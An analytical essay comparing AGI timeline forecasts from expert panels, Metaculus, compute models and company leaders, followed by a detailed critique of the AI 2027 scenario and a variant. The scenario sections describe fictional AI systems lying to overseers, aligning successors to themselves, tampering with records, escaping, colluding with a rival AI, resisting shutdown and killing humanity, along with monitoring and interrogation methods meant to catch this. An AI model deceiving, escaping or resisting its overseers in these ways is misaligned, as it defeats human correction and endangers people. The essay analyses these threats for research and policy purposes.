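The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public. Many of them respond more than once, so the institute can tell whether they have changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026, which use an unusually exact definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.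 Conditional on that agreement, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The year 2050 therefore doesn't account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance assuming it happens this century reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts put the chance under that assumption at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would pass 62.5% in about 2057.

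Many of these experts seem to expect AI to transform the world before it meets their definition of AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians.

The panel has underestimated progress on measures of AI capability. The median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in about October. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

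Todd, a LEAP panelist, found that superforecasters had generally underestimated progress more than AI experts had. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from 2021 to 2023, when superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin of any group tested. Forecasters who habitually expect little change probably do well on most political questions but badly on something that doubles every few months.

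In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of debate.

But as Todd points out, most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. It is also unclear how well accuracy on short-term questions predicts accuracy about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

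### Metaculus and betting markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. It combines these into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent ones, and it scores forecasters on accuracy instead of paying them for winning bets. Sarma and colleagues say it has a strong record on questions that have already resolved, most of which are much narrower than questions about AGI.

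Two questions on Metaculus show how much a forecast date can depend on the definition alone. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 8, 2030 for the first "general" AI, more than three years later. Newspapers would call either one AGI. Both definitions require a single system that passes several tests, but the tests for "general" AI are harder. The system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and it needs robotic skills such as assembling a model car from instructions.

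The forecast date for general AI has also moved a great deal over the years. The table combines figures from Sarma and colleagues, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and Metaculus itself.

| Date of forecast | Median for general AI |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| 2022 | mid-2057 |
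| 2023 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | mid-2030 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

Nearly all of the change came before the end of 2023. Since then the date has varied by a couple of years and ended up close to where it was.

Metaculus forecasters, who were too slow about benchmarks, were too early on the question about weakly general AI. Their median forecast moved from January 2026 in 2023 to December 2026 by December 2024. One possible reason is that someone has to build a single system, run all the tests and announce the result. AI companies have little reason to do this, even if their models could pass.

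In a prediction market, people bet on their forecasts. The market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the play-money site Manifold, uses the Metaculus criteria. In December 2025 its expected date was 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus median. Part of the gap may be because the Manifold date is an average, and a small chance of a very late date pushes an average later than a median.

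Betting real money gives people a stronger reason to be accurate, but it works poorly for forecasting distant events. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2050, and who can earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay only about 39 cents today for a bet that pays a dollar then. That price would look like a 39% chance. Sarma and colleagues add that few people trade on such questions, so a wealthy investor in AI could move the price on purpose.

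### Models of compute and economic growth

The most influential compute model was Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, using the human brain as a guide, and then used trends in chip prices, algorithms and willingness to spend to project when someone could afford that much. The median date was about 2050.

One of Cotra's anchors was the computation a brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ operations if it performs 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). GPT-4 took twenty times as much compute to train and wasn't transformative, so this anchor was too low by itself. Cotra spread her probability over several anchors, most of them far higher.

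Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, but how much this matters depends on how quickly compute grows. An error of a factor of 1,000 moves the forecast date by 20 years if effective compute doubles every two years, but by only three if it grows tenfold a year. Effective compute has grown faster than Cotra assumed, which has moved the model's dates earlier and made the uncertainty about the brain less important.

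Davidson's takeoff model added AI's own contribution to research, and Epoch AI's GATE added the rest of the economy. GATE has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, and the second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The third calculates how fast the economy grows as a result and how much of the extra output goes back into AI. GATE therefore produces paths for investment, automation and growth as well as a date, 2034.

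GATE can show whether a scenario's economics are consistent, such as whether a company could pay for the data centres in the story. But the model's link from compute to automated tasks is a guess, and no economy has yet automated enough work to test it. Sarma and colleagues put economic forecasts among the least robust signals about AI.

Metaculus forecasters expect much less growth than *AI 2027* depicts. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, which would double the economy in just under ten years. The robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in about one year. But only 35 people had answered the question, and the AGI they were considering may be much weaker than the superintelligence in the story.

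### Leaders of AI companies

Two founders of Google DeepMind gave short timelines in late 2026. Demis Hassabis expected AGI, by which he meant a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal (*'It's Soon'*, October 2026). Shane Legg provisionally gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", which sounds like a lower bar, before 2028, according to Digg (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Sarma and colleagues report that Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

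AI company leaders see unreleased models that outsiders can't, but they also raise money from investors who want to hear that AGI is close. Their companies' spending is weak evidence for their forecasts, because the same people make the forecasts and decide the spending.

Two reviews of company leaders' predictions reach different conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled public predictions had come true. The misses included Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's claim that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The Ledger's five predictions were chosen for being high-profile and are too few to contradict Todd's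 view. Both reviews suggest adding some time to company leaders' forecasts.

### The dates side by side

Unless the table says otherwise, each date is a median.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Exact event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | likely in 2027 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
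| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | One system passes the tests for "weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| GATE, 2025 | AI can do all the work tasks in the model | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
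| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The event that the scenario forecasters predict is narrower than most of the others. AI could replace the researchers at an AI company while still being worse than a good lawyer or accountant at much of their work, so a date of 2027 for the first event doesn't strictly contradict 2050 for the last. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028, while LEAP's experts give only a 20% chance of something similar by 2039. Differing definitions can't explain that gap, and the two groups disagree about whether AI research will produce AI that speeds up further research.

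### Gaps in the methods

The April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues found weaknesses in all of these methods. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it. AI researchers know the technology but have little training in forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and no evidence shows how to weight the two groups' forecasts. A few small teams built the influential models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them. There is also no tested model of how an AI's abilities turn into changes in society.

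Even short-term forecasting records depend on benchmarks, which AI companies can train their models for and sometimes fund. LEAP scores its panelists using FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. The review's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to use it as a schedule, because a company that fell behind would lose to competitors.

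The review rates specific dates as a weak signal and the general shift towards earlier dates as a strong one, since surveys, markets and models all moved the same way. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the forecasters read the same news and each other's work, as the review partly acknowledges. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters. The review also says the range of estimates has narrowed, which is hard to see in the table above.

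Its practical advice is better. It suggests that planners decide in advance which observable signs would force them to reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself. If METR's recent doubling time holds, models that can now complete one-week tasks would complete four-week tasks in about seven months.

### What a story adds and what it leaves out

The Metaculus forecast moved from 2033 to 2030 during 2026, but readers can't tell why from the date alone. In a scenario, each event follows from earlier ones, so a reader who doubts one event, such as the theft of a model's weights, can see which later events depend on it.

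Scenarios are most useful for politics, which surveys usually cover one question at a time. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 experts whether a few actors would still control frontier AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected it to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of countries and other groups. The result doesn't show what a government would do in either case, whereas a scenario can describe the decisions that one outcome would force. However, forecasts about governments have been among the least accurate parts of earlier scenarios.

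People can also check many of a scenario's predictions within a year, but they have to wait much longer to check a median forecast of 2047. LEAP shares this advantage because its questions cover revenue and benchmarks as well as AGI.

Scenarios are clearly worse at giving probabilities. Someone who gives many events a 70% chance can later check whether about 70% of them happened, but a single story can't be checked this way. Scenarios also cover few futures. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same breakthroughs in 2027, so it is of little use to a planner who expects AGI in 2045, where LEAP's experts put much of their probability.

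A vivid story can also anchor readers' expectations, so that they adjust too little from its date and its other details. Readers of *AI 2027* may picture one American company well ahead of the rest, although the real race has been closer. A government that prepared only for that story might plan to supervise one company and then have to deal with four.

### Letting panels and markets price the story

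Scenario writers are good at noticing which events would matter, and panels and markets are better at estimating how likely those events are, so each kind of forecast can be used to correct the other. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens) because decision-makers want to know what their choices would change.

LEAP already does some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions written to test whether AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes another round, which asked when a major government would restrict the release of a model.

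Metaculus forecasters' median estimate for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence is 28 months, with a middle range of about 8 months to almost ten years. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts nine months, just inside the fast end of that range, though it starts from a different point. The forecasters also give an 11% chance that a government project will develop the first AGI, and expect a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to begin in February 2028.

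A panel could estimate the probability of a whole scenario by turning each of the few events its ending depends on into a question with a deadline and a clear test. For example, if a leading company reports that AI has made its research ten times faster, will the American government take formal control of that company's models within six months? Each question would assume that the earlier events had happened, so multiplying the panel's probabilities would give the chance of the whole path. The scenario's writer would have to defend any step the panel thought very unlikely, or change the story.

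Conditional questions can mislead people who use them to choose a policy. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be advancing quickly or slowly, and that an agreement between the United States and China would halve the chance of fully automated AI research by 2029.

| | AI advancing fast | AI advancing slowly | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the countries sign | 40% | 10% | 25% |
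| Chance of automated research without an agreement | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| Chance of automated research with an agreement | 40% | 5% | 33% |

The agreement halves the risk in both columns, but the overall risk is almost the same with or without it. Governments are more likely to sign when AI is advancing fast, so 80% of the agreements happen in the more dangerous case. A market could price the overall risk perfectly, both with and without an agreement, and still make the agreement look almost useless. Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking each question twice, once assuming AI has passed some milestone by the date of signing and once assuming it has not.

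## The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027

Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027 on whether to stop using Agent-4. Worried researchers have no proof that Agent-4 is misaligned, but they can show that the company's methods would fail to detect or remove any hidden agenda in a model. Their opponents answer that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while running on secure computers under Agent-3's supervision. The Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so stopping would also give up the American lead unless the government negotiated a last-minute treaty or sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes.

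The head of OpenBrain pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

### The race ending

OpenBrain edits its written principles for Agent-4 and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 is as misaligned as before but more cautious.

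Agent-4's main task is to design Agent-5, so it faces the same problem its developers had, which is how to make a more capable successor share its goals. It succeeds, using 300,000 copies of itself working at 60 times human speed. Agent-4's own goals are a jumble that even it finds hard to sort out, so it postpones that question and builds Agent-5 around one purpose, making the world safe for Agent-4. When the staff ask about this research, Agent-4 pretends that it is too complicated for people to understand, because a clear explanation might help them align Agent-4.

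OpenBrain starts to use Agent-5 in November. Agents 2, 3 and 4 still monitor everything, but two of them are obsolete and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. AI 2027 points out that this would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine.

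China's General Secretary then offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. DeepCent is now three months behind, and he fears both American power and misaligned AI. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

By the end of December, senior officials consult Agent-5 for hours a day, and people have probably lost their last chance to keep control. In 2028 Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries hand more military decisions to AI and rapidly build robot factories. The Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing and secretly agrees to work with it against people.

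In 2029 the two governments sign a peace treaty that their AIs proposed. They replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. It has no rival. Waiting improves its chances, and people trust it more the longer nothing goes wrong, so it waits until mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories. It then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

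### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message each other in English. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions. Every version claims that its research is too complicated to explain, a simple lie that they can all choose without communicating, but they contradict each other when asked detailed follow-up questions. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to read a model's internals, and has hidden this so that it can align the next model to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

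Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English rather than neuralese. OpenBrain paraphrases its thoughts to disrupt any hidden messages, and for large tasks uses separate copies to make, explain and carry out the plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same, but people would notice any substantial plotting. It is also weaker, speeding up AI research by a factor of barely 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

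To protect OpenBrain's position, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private companies for national defence. The government effectively closes the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their compute to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. According to a note in *AI 2027*, American companies own about 70%, but the part OpenBrain doesn't get is too scattered, too hard to secure or already in critical use.

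By December, DeepCent has caught up anyway. China wants a mutual slowdown, but neither government trusts the other to honour one, and they reach no agreement. In January 2028 the researchers produce Safer-2, which is aligned. They do this by trying many training methods, reading the resulting models' thoughts to see which principles took hold, and changing the training accordingly. Safer-2 then helps them oversee Safer-3, a more capable model whose reasoning people can't fully follow. By February, Safer-3 makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model.

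America has regained the lead and goes back to racing. Safer-3 lists a deal with China among the President's options, but he chooses the strategy "We win, they lose". Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in the form of Safer-4. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, because if Safer-4 is misaligned they won't find out until it is too late, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The slowdown has delayed superintelligence by only four months, compared with its arrival in December 2027 in the race ending.

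A treaty follows in July, much like the one in the race ending. DeepCent-2 is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 agrees to give it a minority of the resources in space, and the two design Consensus-1 to enforce both the public treaty and the private one. Unlike the negotiating AIs in the race ending, Safer-4 is loyal to people, or at least to Americans, and it reports the whole discussion to the White House. Around 2030, AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government, and the United States ends up in control of a world government.

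In the slowdown ending, people are safe from AI, but the Oversight Committee still controls it. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It allows a mostly fair 2028 election and gives both parties the same access to AI. AI 2027 considers it plausible that the committee then gives up its power to Congress and the public, or that it keeps that power permanently, so the ending leaves open whether people will live in a democracy.

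### Does Agent-4 have to be misaligned?

If Agent-4 had been aligned, the vote to continue might have turned out well, at least for whoever gave it orders. *AI 2027* explains the misalignment as a side effect of training. OpenBrain first succeeds in training the model to be a helpful, honest assistant. It then trains the model much more intensively to succeed at long, difficult tasks. Strict honesty sometimes gets in the way, so the model's standard of honesty gradually loosens. The model also learns to gather information and resources, at first as a way of helping its users. Checking each time whether this helps them takes compute, so the model eventually stops checking and pursues information and resources for their own sake. By then the model can look good to its trainers, and further safety training hardly changes its goals.

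Each of these steps is plausible, but AI 2027 acknowledges that researchers disagree about what goals such an AI would have. The race ending also requires a particular kind of misalignment. Agent-3 is misaligned too, though it isn't plotting against anyone. A successor with the same faults might do great damage, but it wouldn't spend three years preparing to replace humanity.

Agent-4 also has to solve its own alignment problem within about a month. If that were too hard even for 300,000 superhuman researchers, Agent-4 would have good reason to delay Agent-5, and the race ending would go differently. If it were fairly easy, OpenBrain's staff might have solved it first. The plot therefore depends on the problem being too hard for the staff but solvable by Agent-4. Agent-4 is so capable that this range is quite wide, but the real problem may fall outside it.

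### Can people recover in time?

The slowdown ending depends on people catching Agent-4 lying. Questioning suspects separately works best when they have not prepared a story, and Agent-4 had weeks to prepare one. A model that can design its own successor could presumably have given every copy the same detailed account in advance. Real developers would also start from a weak position, since OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch even GPT-6 Astra deliberately doing badly on a test.

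Next, the researchers have to solve alignment before the delay grows too long. Suppose Safer-1 speeds up alignment research 20-fold, as much as other AI research. The two months or so between Safer-1 and Safer-2 would then equal a little over three years of ordinary human work. If the problem needs 20 years of such work, OpenBrain would have to wait a year, but DeepCent catches up within about two months. The speedup may also be less than 20-fold, because people don't fully trust the AI and still have to read the experiment reports and argue about them.

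*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a LessWrong forum discussion, asks whether AI that reasons in readable text could become capable enough for this plan to work. In the story, OpenBrain loses most of its research speed in October when it gives up neuralese, yet by January Safer-2, which has a similar readable design, roughly matches Agent-4. If neuralese is as useful as the earlier chapters suggest, giving it up should probably leave OpenBrain at a more lasting disadvantage.

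Switching from Agent-4 to Safer-1 makes OpenBrain's AI research 3.5 times slower, while the merger gives it only 2.5 times as much compute. Even if research speed rose in proportion to compute, OpenBrain would still be slower than before. To make up the difference, it needs both the merger and the rapid improvement from Safer-1 to Safer-2.

The merger may be legally possible. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, also mentions the Defense Production Act as a possible basis, since it lets the government compel companies to accept national defence contracts. But the paper warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving the companies separate. In the story, the merger happens quickly because the rival companies' leaders cooperate. They bring no lawsuits, accept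 token payments for their compute and get a share of the power in return. If even one large company sued, OpenBrain might have to wait for the compute during the months when it needed it most. Without the merger, it would have only twice DeepCent's compute, rather than five times as much.

### Too lucky or too certain

Some critics who find the race ending believable think the slowdown ending relies on a series of lucky breaks. They expect the American and Chinese leaders to treat misalignment as a supervision problem that better management can solve, instead of accepting that they need a different kind of AI. They also expect a country that returns to a weaker model to fall behind permanently. If both countries stopped, people who wanted to continue could move their projects elsewhere. Agent-4 might well have read *AI 2027* during training, in which case it would know that a committee could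 shut it down and would prepare for this.

The authors concede much of this. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and that people muddle through thanks to luck, hard work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Their endorsement of slowing down in October 2027 doesn't depend on the happy ending, because a small chance of recovery is better than none.

Other critics doubt that misaligned AI would win as easily as it does in the race ending. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own computers and is explicitly loyal to them. It would give them advice that didn't come from Agent-5 and some help defending themselves. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. He added that academics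 or small companies might work it out in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and OpenBrain or Agent-5 might sabotage their efforts.

Kokotajlo's reply fits the story, but it depends on OpenBrain being far ahead. If other companies were only a month or two behind, one of them might have an aligned model strong enough to affect the outcome. The claim that AI would kill everyone is also separate from the claim that it would take over. Some people who expect AI to take control doubt that it would use a weapon, because it could keep people as something like pets. That would still be a catastrophe, and it would follow from the same vote.

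### Several close competitors

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a variant that Kokotajlo's group published early that year, deals with some of these objections. It makes two main changes. The first is that OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. This fits the real race better, because the leading American companies have been closer together than the original story predicted. The second is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. In his comments on the variant, Kokotajlo admits that the slowdown ending was flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

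Close competition pushes companies to sell powerful models early to raise money. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. The model's records show that it had identified the danger but did not report it. After a public outcry, the government increases its oversight and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%.

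Agent-4 prepares for its discovery by letting Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent, it allies with the Chinese model. In October, the American government orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is probably misaligned. But the stolen copy has already escaped from DeepCent. It publishes its weights online and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen countries accept.

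By December, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally control weapons in several countries but estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. So they offer Elara-3 a deal. The countries sign a treaty and switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months, while the AIs secretly divide up space.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Several competitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest American rivals | 3–9 months behind | 3–9 months behind | 1 month behind |
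| What happens to Agent-4 | designs its successor | OpenBrain shuts it down | escapes and spreads |
| Aligned AI in the negotiations | none | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| Treaty | 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| Resources in space left to people | none | most | a quarter |

In the variant, competition makes slowing down harder for each company, but it also shows the public what AI can do and produces a greater variety of models, one of which happens to be aligned. The author emphasises the last two effects. More intense racing makes little difference to the plot because OpenBrain used only 3% of its compute for alignment even in the original story.

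Competition alone doesn't explain the better result, because the variant also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government is somewhat more competent, and both assumptions help people. A fairer test would change only the number of companies. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. But he took the story seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

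### The warning signs of 2026

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes real cases from 2026 in which advanced models got around guardrails meant to prevent unauthorised actions. These cases are in one way clearer evidence than OpenBrain's committee has, because people can see that a model broke a rule, but they are weaker evidence of a hidden agenda. A model may break a rule simply to finish its task, whereas one with long-term plans like Agent-4's would try to avoid any violation that people might notice.

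These incidents are more like the hospital deaths in the variant than the signs in OpenBrain's memo. A closer match for the memo would be a model that did better at alignment research when researchers disrupted its thinking with random noise, or one that kept thinking about deception when nothing in its task called for it.

The political response also looks more like the variant. According to the Arms Control Association, the rogue behaviour was one reason the Trump administration reconsidered its efforts to remove regulatory barriers to AI development. Another was a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. In the original scenario, the public doesn't hear about Agent-4 until the leak in October 2027, when the committee has very little time left.

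Early incidents help only if companies fix the cause. After the hospital deaths, NeuroMorph's safety team finds that its models had seemed to cheat less mainly because they had become better at hiding it. A real company that saw fewer incidents after retraining its agents would have to rule out the same explanation.

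## The arguments for racing and for slowing down

The choice facing the committee in *AI 2027* became a public argument in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. President Trump did not, and said the next day that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026).

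### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner made the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks the leader could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them, by locating its submarines and sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones.

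Aschenbrenner also fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence would never end. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or rebel, but robots programmed to obey one leader would not. In 2024 he thought China was behind but could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

He dismisses an AI treaty as "fanciful". Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so building a few more in secret would have changed little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly breaks a treaty could win everything, and every signatory will suspect the others of planning to do the same.

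He also sees racing as a way to make AI safe. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it to work on alignment, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. Under his plan, once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology.

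Slowing down would delay AI's benefits even if no rival existed. Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. By a rough calculation, even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The lost benefits are therefore a serious objection to waiting for decades, but not to waiting a year if the extra year would make AI much safer. An ageing president might see it differently, because getting superintelligence sooner could let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age, as one comment points out under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's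 Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026.

Current advocates of racing mostly talk about China. Leavy (2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*) agrees with Trump that the winner takes all. Trump has said that winning would itself help deal with the risks. According to Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), Trump and his allies consider AI companies' warnings overblown or self-serving.

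### The case for slowing down

The country that builds the first superintelligence may not be able to control it, and if the system is misaligned, it hardly matters which country built it. A race leaves less time for alignment research and moves staff and chips to other work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that an unsafe AGI is quicker and easier to build than a safe one, so developers who ignore safety may well finish first.

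Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the assumptions used to support it, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that an American project would then threaten China's survival, giving China reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. They consider three ways the United States could avoid an attack and find a problem with each. If China didn't understand what superintelligence means, there would be no rival to race against. Keeping the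 project secret wouldn't work, because it would use too much power and too many chips to hide. If China held back because it expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

Spying makes the trap worse. If China can steal the American models, the United States has spent money on a lead it doesn't have, but if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

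Katzke and Futerman also think the racers' assumption makes losing control more likely. To overpower every other country's military and AI, one country's AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to check it. And if the United States did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy that racing was meant to protect.

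This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who believes in the decisive advantage. It is much weaker against someone who wants the United States to stay ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons, because a modest advantage would not provoke a war.

The preventive attack is the least certain step. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The danger of war may therefore be low for most of the race and high near the end.

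Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. If they are right, an American sprint could push China into racing. However, Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing when the evidence became impossible to ignore. He never claimed that it already was, so its calm in 2026 doesn't refute his prediction.

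### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI developers who cut corners on safety to win a race. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

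A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team lowers its safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. If there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on

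s = µ / (e × n),

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because recklessness then counts for less compared with skill.

The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 2, meaning the gap between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
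| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

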